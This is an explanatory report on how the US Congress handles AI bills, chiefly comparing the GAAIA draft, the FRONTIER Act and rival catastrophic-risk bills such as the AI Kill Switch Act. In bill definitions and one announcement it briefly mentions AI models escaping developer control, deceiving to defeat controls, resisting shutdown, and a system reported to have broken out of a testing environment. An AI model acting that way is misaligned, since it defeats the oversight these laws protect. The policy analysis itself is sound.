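# Coordinating Catastrophic-Risk AI Bills with Other Federal AI Legislation in the US Congress

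## How Congress makes AI law, and the kinds of AI bill before it

An artificial intelligence (AI) bill becomes law in the United States like any other bill, when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Members of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025 and ends in early January 2027, have introduced many AI bills. A small group of them, the catastrophic-risk bills, addresses rare, very large harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, or a system that its operators can no longer control. Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026. Far more bills deal with children's chatbots, deepfakes, hiring, layoffs, research money and chip exports. Many of these affect the same companies and federal agencies as the catastrophic-risk bills, so someone has to make the two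 sets fit together, or at least identify where they conflict.

### From draft to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Members and their staff usually have nonpartisan attorneys in their chamber's Legislative Counsel office turn a proposal into statutory language, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Sponsors who want comments before committing can publish the text as a discussion draft, which has no bill number or formal standing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this in June 2026 with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), a 269-page package. In July they introduced its part on frontier models (models above a legal threshold of training computation) as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

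Once a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to committee. In the House, the Speaker, on the parliamentarian's advice, sends the bill to every committee whose subjects it touches and names one of them as primary. Each committee may work only on its own portion. The Senate almost always refers a bill only to the committee that handles the bill's main subject.

The committee's chair then decides whether to take up the bill. Committees receive many more bills than they can study, and most go no further. If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members offer amendments (sometimes replacing the entire text) and vote on whether to report the result to the full chamber. A hearing often comes first but isn't required. Broad AI bills have tended to stall in committee. The White House gave lawmakers a blueprint for AI legislation in March 2026, but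 months later The Center Square reported that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber.

The majority party's leaders control which bills reach the House floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote, so it suits bills that few members oppose. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, to set the terms of debate for a bill. That bill can then pass by simple majority, so a united majority party can pass almost any bill it wants.

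A Senate majority usually can't force a final vote on a bill by itself. Most questions in the Senate carry no time limit on debate, so opponents can filibuster, blocking a final vote by insisting on more debate or merely threatening to. Senators can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion to limit debate, and the Senate votes on the motion two days of session later. If three-fifths of senators agree, usually 60, debate is limited and the bill can reach a final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Opponents can filibuster the motion to take up a bill as well as the bill itself, so supporters may have to find 60 votes more than once. Neither party has held 60 seats in more than a decade, so a contested AI bill needs votes from both.

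A senator can avoid all of this by asking for unanimous consent to act on a bill at once. If nobody objects, the chamber does so. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this on 16 September 2026 with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a shutdown switch controlled by the company. He thought it was the only workable idea in the short run. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted him that morning as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the next Congress.

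A single objection from a fellow Republican, Rand Paul of Kentucky, stopped Kennedy. Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Such an objection blocks only the shortcut, so Kennedy can still seek a committee vote and floor time, but then he needs the 60 votes. Senators often object privately through what they call a hold, warning the majority leader, who then doesn't make the request.

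The two chambers must then agree on identical text. They trade amended versions, or they appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the result, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Overrides are rare, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position well before the signing stage. That will matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress under a Republican president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the veto as the main limit on what the new Congress can do about AI and expects it to favor light regulation. Londono welcomes that outcome, but the two-thirds requirement limits Congress whether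 or not readers share that preference.

All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. When the 119th ends, every unfinished bill expires, including those that one chamber has already passed. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the text under a new number and restart the process.

### Five kinds of bill

The AI bills before the 119th Congress fall roughly into five kinds. The examples here come from the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists and briefly summarizes pending bills.

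| Kind | Example | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Make developers of advanced AI take part in an Energy Department program that evaluates dangers such as loss of control |
| Children and consumers | CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Require family accounts for children who use AI chatbots, and parental consent for teenagers |
| Particular uses of AI | Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act (H.R. 9734) | Stop private Medicare plans from denying prior authorization on an AI output unless a physician reviews the decision |
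| Workforce | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department |
| Innovation, research and chips | CREATE AI Act (S. 4441) | Set up a national computing and data resource for AI research |

The categories overlap, and trackers sort bills into them differently. Steptoe puts the FRONTIER Act under restrictions on developers but the Risk Evaluation Act under directives to federal agencies, so a reader who checks only one heading will miss a directly competing bill. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, files the layoff-reporting bill under "Mitigating Harms" and keeps a separate category for workforce development. Titles can also be confusing, because different bills share them. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Kevin Mullin each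 have a CHATBOT Act, with different contents. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act deals with AI-generated sexual abuse images, while the SAFE AI Act that three House members published as a discussion draft in December 2026 deals with frontier models. Bill numbers, where they exist, are a more reliable way to identify bills when comparing them.

On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's list of AI bills had 192 entries, counting a House bill and its Senate companion as one. Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law, in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. Ten more bills had passed one chamber. Four of them concern small businesses or the federal agency that serves them. Leaving aside the annual defense bill, none of the ten places catastrophic-risk duties on the companies that build frontier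 models.

Steptoe doesn't try to list every AI bill, so the number introduced is higher. A count of separate AI laws also misses provisions that Congress passes inside larger bills. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* noted that the 2026 defense authorization included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Still, one enactment from 192 entries gives a fair idea of a stand-alone AI bill's chances of becoming law.

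### State law, and the line at release

Nearly every argument about how these bills fit together involves preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Several states have passed AI laws, and the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388), for instance, would temporarily suspend certain ones.

A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report a serious incident within 15 days and a state required it within three. A federal floor would leave the state's three-day rule in force, while a ceiling would preempt it. The FRONTIER Act has been close to both. According to Steptoe's summary, its July text would have barred states from placing new substantive duties on developers in the area of catastrophic-risk transparency, which is a ceiling on that subject.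 Trahan had revised the bill by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that neither the revision nor the two other main frontier bills then under consideration would preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The other distinction is between development rules and deployment rules. Development rules govern how a company builds and tests a model before release. For example, Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) would require a developer to give a federal security center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it. Deployment rules govern how a company offers a model, or how people use it, after release. The Conversational AI Services Act (H.R. 9757), for instance, would require a chatbot service to tell a minor that it is an AI at the start of each conversation and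 at least every three hours. Catastrophic-risk bills lean towards development rules, and bills on children, consumers and particular uses lean towards deployment rules, but the division isn't strict. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it, and the FRONTIER Act's July text would cover this by letting the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development, deployment or "internal use".

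### Where the bills collide, and who sorts them out

Many of the 192 entries duplicate one another. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 3952), the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) and the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would each write into law an AI evaluation center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Obernolte is a lead sponsor of two of the three, so the duplication is probably deliberate. A provision in two bills has two chances of passing, but if both bills advanced, someone would have to remove one copy.

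Direct contradictions between bills are harder to fix. The RISE Act (S. 2081) would shield some AI developers who meet certain conditions from civil liability, while the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would create a new federal right to sue developers for harm. To pass both, Congress would have to specify which law prevails when a developer meets the RISE Act's conditions and a customer sues under the AI LEAD Act. Reporting deadlines can also conflict. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would give developers seven days to report certain events to the Commerce Department, while the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which puts the Department of Homeland Security in charge, would give them 15 days. A company could have to report the same event twice, under different deadlines and definitions.

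Definitions can also create gaps, because bills with individually sensible boundaries can still leave children uncovered when taken together. Cruz's CHATBOT Act covers websites and apps that provide an AI chatbot "as its primary function". It would seem not to cover a chatbot in a video game or a talking doll, though the doll would be covered if Congress also passed the AI Children's Toy Safety Act (H.R. 8382).

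Even compatible bills compete for the same few committee sessions. The American Leadership in AI Act combines more than 20 proposals, and the American Action Forum lists seven House committees with a claim to jurisdiction over it. The bill was introduced in the same week as Cruz's CHATBOT Act, and Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, which covered both, described the field as "more crowded — and blurrier".

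Bills can also depend on one another for votes. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard replacing them is too weak, so the strength of a safety bill directly affects a preemption bill's chances. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (H.R. 9442) explicitly depends on other legislation, since it would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that include federal review of AI products before release.

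No single office is responsible for fitting these bills together. Legislative counsel draft what a member asks for, and the parliamentarian advises on where a bill should go, so coordination is left to whoever has a reason to do it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described most of these people at work in mid-September. As sponsors, John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were still working on a bill whose text they had not released. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on the same bill and hoping for a markup, but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Cantwell, whose support would help secure that agreement, was not part of the talks.

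Party leaders have the most say over floor time, and Republican leaders were not looking for more bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies that "they can self-police". The leaders' reluctance did not extend to every kind of AI bill. Ten months earlier, House Republican leaders had been pressing a proposal to preempt state AI laws while President Trump's staff drafted an executive order to the same end, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported. In posts that Roll Call quoted, Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong president. Any of these bills would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

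## Choosing between one broad bill and several narrow ones

A member who wants Congress to act on several AI subjects can put them all in one bill or write a bill for each. Obernolte and Trahan tried both, releasing the broad GAAIA on 4 June 2026 and introducing the narrower, 74-page FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The two texts share lead sponsors and much of their wording, so comparing them is an unusually good way to see what a narrow bill gains and loses. The comparison is imperfect because the sponsors also rewrote the frontier provisions, including an unpopular clause on state law.

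### What GAAIA contained

The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has four titles and 45 sections, not counting the opening section that names it. The title on frontier governance, which contains eleven of those sections, would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation office, a basis in statute and put it in charge of a new system of safety audits. Large developers would have had to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to check their work. The title would also have protected whistleblowers, displaced state laws on model development for three years, raised penalties for fraud committed with AI, and ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech.

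The workforce title was the longest, with 21 sections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of GAAIA from Trahan's office, it would have paid for AI teaching in schools, scholarships, and up to eight AI centers at community colleges and career schools. It would also have improved federal statistics on AI and jobs and required regular employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations. Its most direct requirement for employers would have added to the 60 days' notice that federal law already requires before mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoffs, employers would have had to disclose this in the notice and estimate the share of job losses due to AI.

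The cybersecurity title had only three sections. One extended until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Another funded security work by the people who maintain critical open-source software, and required large frontier developers to give them access to AI models for that work. The last title, on research and international cooperation, set up testing programs with the national laboratories and created coalitions with friendly governments on technical standards. It also wrote into law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

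### What changed in seven weeks

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept some of the frontier title almost intact. Large developers must still publish a framework and follow it, and developers must still publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. State attorneys general who sign up to receive incident reports can still sue over violations for up to $1 million a day. Much of the rest is different, as the main provisions other than those on state law show.

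| Subject | GAAIA, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue last calendar year; upper tier above $500 million | All developers above 10^26 operations; two upper tiers based on revenue and AI spending over 36 months |
| Upper tiers | One, "large" | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
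| Outside review | Licensed IVO every six months for large developers, on both compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed IVO, at least every six months, on adequacy for very large ones |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Office in charge | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no funding authorized |
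| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | None |
| Expiry | Main frontier sections end after three years | None |
| Workforce, cybersecurity, research | 34 sections | None |

The FRONTIER Act shares audit vocabulary with GAAIA but separates two jobs that GAAIA gave to one organization, checking that a developer followed its own framework and judging whether the framework was good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer needs a yearly compliance audit, which any competent third party without a financial interest in the company can perform. Only a very large developer must also hire a licensed IVO to judge the framework's adequacy. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, compares this to grading an essay, where a professor can quickly see that a student has answered the prompt but needs much longer to judge whether the argument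 is sound.

Both texts set the same test of adequacy, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines that risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Qualifying incidents include an attack with no meaningful human oversight, a model's escape from its developer's control, and help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

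The newer FRONTIER Act requires faster incident reporting than GAAIA but is narrower in one respect. GAAIA's list of reportable incidents included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The FRONTIER Act omits that item and adds two others: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls. If users found a way past a model's safeguards against helping with bioweapons, and the developer closed the gap before anyone was harmed, GAAIA would have required a report within 15 days, while the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't require one. The FRONTIER Act is stricter about risks from a company's internal use of its models. GAAIA only gave large developers a confidential channel for reporting these risks, while the FRONTIER Act requires a summary every three months unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule.

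The biggest addition lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a frontier model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones carry up to ten years in prison. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process.

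The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill, gives CAISI no role. GAAIA gave CAISI 27 duties, from licensing IVOs to helping list priority occupations for AI training, and let it pay technical experts above normal federal rates. The FRONTIER Act moves the licensing and rule-writing to the new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. Its only fees cover the cost of registering large developers, so supervising IVOs would depend on money that Congress provides elsewhere. King argues that CAISI can be useful without being a regulator and that Congress should fund its technical work anyway. King may be right, but that funding would have to come from another bill.

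The FRONTIER Act removes GAAIA's expiry date, so the system would run until Congress repealed it. Under GAAIA, developers had a year after enactment to publish frameworks and hire IVOs, and the sections requiring this ended after three years. The system would therefore have run for about two years before Congress had to renew it.

### Three developers under the two texts

Three example companies make the tiers easier to judge. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The comparison assumes that they have no affiliates. It also assumes that they earned their revenue evenly over the past 36 months, because GAAIA considers only revenue from the previous calendar year.

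| Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Frontier duties under GAAIA | Frontier duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million and $0.8 billion | Reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days | Reports on new models; incident reports within 72 hours |
| No revenue and $3 billion | None | Reports on new models; incident reports within 72 hours |
| $8 billion and $20 billion | The same reports as the first company, plus a framework and an IVO review every six months | The same reports as the other two, plus a framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, quarterly summaries of internal risk, and an IVO review at least every six months |

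All three would also be subject to emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act most clearly improves on GAAIA in its treatment of the laboratory without revenue. GAAIA would have let the laboratory spend $3 billion on frontier models without any of the frontier duties, although, like other employers, it could not have retaliated against whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act puts it in the base tier but not the "large" tier, which requires revenue as well as spending, so it still needs no framework, audit or registration. If it never releases a model, its only duty is to report incidents.

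King calls the double condition a loophole and proposes that either revenue or spending should be enough to make a developer "very large". This laboratory still wouldn't qualify, because its $3 billion is well below the $10 billion line. To move it up, Congress would have to change the "large" tier in the same way, and the $600 million company would then move up too, on its revenue alone. King also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms may let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

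GAAIA would have required the $600 million company to have a framework and an IVO only if more than $500 million of that money came in during the last calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would require neither, because the company's spending is too low.

The newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires less of some mid-sized developers. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years would have needed an IVO under GAAIA. Under the FRONTIER Act it needs only the compliance audit, and no licensed outsider has to judge whether its safety plan is good enough. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a cosponsor, defended the general approach in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying that tying coverage to development spending would let smaller innovators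 build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

### Where the dropped parts went

Several of the missing provisions have counterparts in separate bills, though the match is rarely exact.

| Dropped from GAAIA | Separate bill on the subject | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Stronger, since it also covers warnings about serious dangers that break no law |
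| Legal basis for CAISI | S. 3952, H.R. 8516 and H.R. 9363 | Each would write an AI evaluation center into law, but none was drafted to run the FRONTIER Act's audits |
| National AI research resource | CREATE AI Act (S. 4441) | Same purpose |
| AI statements in layoff notices | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Related, but it requires reports to the Labor Department |

The whistleblower provision is the most serious loss for a catastrophic-risk bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock (2026) had already found GAAIA's version weak because it protected only people who reported violations of federal law, and state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. Frontier development could create serious dangers without breaking any law, so Bullock preferred Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act,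 which covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security. Trahan's office had signaled that it might strengthen the section, but the section was dropped.

The FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including a company's employees, can report a critical safety incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, therefore slightly overstates the problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* when it complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. But the bill has no channel for reporting other violations, and it doesn't stop a company from firing an employee who reports an incident.

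A separate bill to renew the cybersecurity law would not necessarily be easier to pass. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long-term renewal had already stalled, partly because of political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency.

### What the comments changed

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported that the sponsors invited comments on GAAIA from companies, researchers and the public. Most of the criticism concerned state law. GAAIA would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and according to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. The FRONTIER Act instead blocks new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

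That change has the best-documented link to a shift in support. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed GAAIA in June because its clause on state law reached too far, and later called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)". *ICYMI*, a release from Trahan's office, attributes the reversal to the narrower clause. This is the sponsor's account of its own success, but the texts of the two bills confirm that the clause was narrowed.

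Bullock's view changed just as much. The July article called GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state law. After the revision, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but added that it still had flaws and looked hard to pass. The quote comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions compiled by Trahan's office, which favors praise. Even so, several contributors asked for more changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for instance, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

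ARI's position changed less. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, had called GAAIA's displacement of state law a "generational mistake". In July ARI welcomed some of the revisions but still opposed displacing state law, partly because the clause no longer had an expiry date. It also objected to letting developers decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. The emergency power partly addresses this objection, but the government can use it only after a developer has decided, and only where the danger is imminent.

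Other comments produced partial fixes. Bullock pointed out that GAAIA didn't clearly require a developer to do anything meaningful about an auditor's recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer has 14 days to tell its IVO what it has done or intends to do about them, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Short of that, the bill still doesn't expressly require a developer to follow the recommendations, and it leaves regulations to define when corrective action is mandatory.

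Public Citizen, a consumer group, had a different complaint about GAAIA. Its *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* lists harms that the bill ignored, including discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, AI companions and deepfakes. The list is slightly unfair on fraud, since GAAIA would have raised some criminal penalties, but otherwise reasonable. The FRONTIER Act adds no federal protection on any of these subjects, but it leaves states more room to act.

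### Why the sponsors split the bill

The sponsors have said more about why they revised the frontier provisions than about why they dropped the other three titles. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act as an update of GAAIA's "Commerce-focused portions", reworked over seven weeks of feedback. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called it a "targeted bill" and credited researchers, experts and civil society with improving it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, came closest to giving a tactical reason when he said that Congress needed a bill that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". In these statements, none of them explained what was wrong with the workforce or research provisions.

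The phrase "Commerce-focused" could refer to the Commerce Department, which would run the new system, or to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the subject. Either reading would help explain why the whistleblower section is missing, because GAAIA sent whistleblowers' complaints to the Secretary of Labor. This explanation is an inference from the text, and the sponsors haven't confirmed it.

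King writes that the sponsors distilled a large package to its core goal, a flexible safety system for frontier models. This describes the result well, but King doesn't cite a statement from either office about the dropped titles. The sponsors may instead have included the workforce and research sections to attract votes, then dropped them once they thought they could manage without them. They may also still intend to introduce other parts separately, since the announcement of the FRONTIER Act says they developed the bill "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework".

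### The case for a package

A broad bill can win votes from members who care little about its main subject. A member indifferent to frontier audits might support GAAIA for its community college centers, and one who disliked the audits might accept them to get other provisions. Roll Call reported that NetChoice, a technology industry group, similarly objected to GAAIA's "aggressive auditing regime" but supported the effort in general, along with its educational and workforce provisions. The FRONTIER Act removed the provisions NetChoice liked and kept the audits, although it limited the more demanding ones to very large developers.

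Yet each added subject brings its own disputes. GAAIA included the stalled renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, which gave a member with a grievance against the cybersecurity agency a reason to oppose a bill about frontier AI. A package also wins support only from people whose subjects it includes. GAAIA was otherwise broad but had nothing substantial on children or consumer protection. Bullock thought it made no political sense to displace state child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in exchange for a bill without child-safety provisions.

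There is little evidence that the extra titles kept the original coalition together. The six members who released GAAIA, three from each party, all sponsored the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors besides Obernolte, so dropping the titles had neither lost nor gained a sponsor by the day of introduction. But these six had negotiated the frontier provisions themselves. A package is supposed to attract members who had no part in the negotiations, and GAAIA never reached a vote that would have shown whether the extra titles did so.

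The other argument for a package is consistency, since one set of drafters can make the parts fit. GAAIA's cybersecurity title required "large frontier developers" to give open-source maintainers access to their models, and the frontier title defined that term. The frontier title also established CAISI, which the maintainers' program was to consult. A separate cybersecurity bill would need its own definition. If its sponsors copied GAAIA's, the same company could be a large frontier developer under one law but not the other, because the FRONTIER Act now defines the term differently.

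Putting everything in one bill makes this kind of coordination easier but doesn't guarantee it. GAAIA's section on CAISI told the office to review audit results and refer problems to the Attorney General for enforcement. But if a company gave CAISI information under the office's listed duties, the same section barred any government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. Read literally, the second rule could have prevented much of the enforcement that the first required. It may have come from an earlier proposal in which CAISI dealt only with companies that took part voluntarily. Someone still has to check a package line by line, which takes longer for a 269-page bill than for a 74-page one.

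### The case for a narrow bill

A narrow bill usually has to satisfy fewer committees. King reports that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two (Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology). GAAIA was a draft and was never referred. But it would have changed layoff law, criminal fraud statutes and a Homeland Security program, so the committees on education and the workforce, the judiciary and homeland security would probably have claimed jurisdiction as well, and each could have delayed the bill.

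The bargain in a narrow bill is also easier to judge, because a member can compare the state rules with the federal ones without also deciding how many scholarships or employment forecasts would make up for a weaker state law. Bullock argued that if GAAIA displaced only state laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting, in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects, that would be "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this exchange than GAAIA does.

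A bargain this narrow, however, leaves the sponsors with less to offer. The FRONTIER Act contains no help for displaced workers, and the sponsors may need the vote of a senator who wants it to reach 60. They would have to add such help back or promise to support another bill, which would be worth less to that senator than text in the same bill. The provisions dropped from the Act may also never pass. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act but never acted on Grassley's bill, the new reporting system would depend on employees whom federal AI law didn't protect.

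Limiting a bill's subjects can also reduce opposition, but the FRONTIER Act's better reception is only weak evidence for this. The critics who changed their minds had mainly objected to the clause on state law, not to the workforce or research titles, so the reception is good evidence for limiting how far a bill overrides state law. A four-title GAAIA with the newer clause might have won over Public Knowledge and Bullock just as well. Events also helped the revised bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, noted in the announcement that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

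A short bill is not guaranteed a vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Splitting a package may let a bill avoid some committees, but each resulting bill needs its own floor time.

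## Checking competing catastrophic-risk bills for conflicts

The FRONTIER Act is one of several proposals covering the same small group of AI models. One rival bill would instead put the Energy Department in charge, another Homeland Security, and another mainly the National Security Agency (NSA). Congress could pass more than one of them, perhaps a year apart or as parts of a larger law. Anyone who wants two of these bills to become law, or wants to move provisions from one to another, has to work out where they overlap.

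### What to compare

A check for conflicts starts with the status of each document. An introduced bill has fixed text that anyone can read, but a draft can change before introduction. Terms that reporters learn from aides are even weaker evidence, because negotiators can drop them the next day and a one-line summary usually omits the definitions that determine who has to comply.

The comparison itself asks the same seven questions of every bill:

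1. Which models and companies does it cover? The threshold may be computing power, cost, revenue or capability, and some definitions leave out models that a company uses only internally.
2. What harm does it address, and must the harm have happened already?
3. What must companies do?
4. Which official or agency oversees them?
5. Can that official stop a model, and for how long?
6. When can a company reach a judge, and in which court?
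7. What are the penalties? A minimum fine works very differently from a maximum.

Checking for conflicts requires reading the bills' own clauses. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". But an article on Lieu's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), describes the bill as allowing emergency action against AI systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Someone who read only the article would greatly overestimate the bill's overlap with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power.

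### Four introduced bills

Four of the bills have text that staff can compare clause by clause. The first is the FRONTIER Act, cited here in its July version. Trahan has since revised it, so anyone relying on a particular clause should check the later text. The second is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The third is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The fourth is Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026 (S. 5061).

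| Question | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act | Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for larger developers | Above 10^26 operations; no revenue test | Over $100 million of computing; company offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it | Models that are, or could be made, highly capable at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
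| Harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No minimum; ranges from loss of control to erosion of civil liberties | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; no minimum for loss of control or resisting shutdown | No separate test |
| Main duty | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | Take part in federal testing; hand over code, data or weights on request | Keep the ability to shut the model down; report incidents within 15 days | Give the NSA access 21 days before release; register the model |
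| Overseer | Commerce Department | Energy Department | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency | NSA and the Commerce Department's standards agency |
| Power to stop a model | Orders of up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | No emergency orders; developers outside the program can't deploy | Orders after an incident, with no expiry date | No orders; a provider that skipped the NSA must withdraw the model to cure the violation |
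| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | No special provision | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | No special provision |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order; prison for willful violations | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | At least $100,000 a day |

The computing thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will diverge as computing gets cheaper, because only the Kill Switch Act's depends on price. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then needs 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million hours, and costs about $139 million. A slightly larger run would exceed both thresholds. If rental prices halved, that run would cost about $70 million,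 which is below the Kill Switch Act's threshold, but it would still exceed the FRONTIER Act's. Homeland Security could correct this, since the Kill Switch Act requires it to update the definitions every year. The act also doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, so an older model could stop being covered as prices fall.

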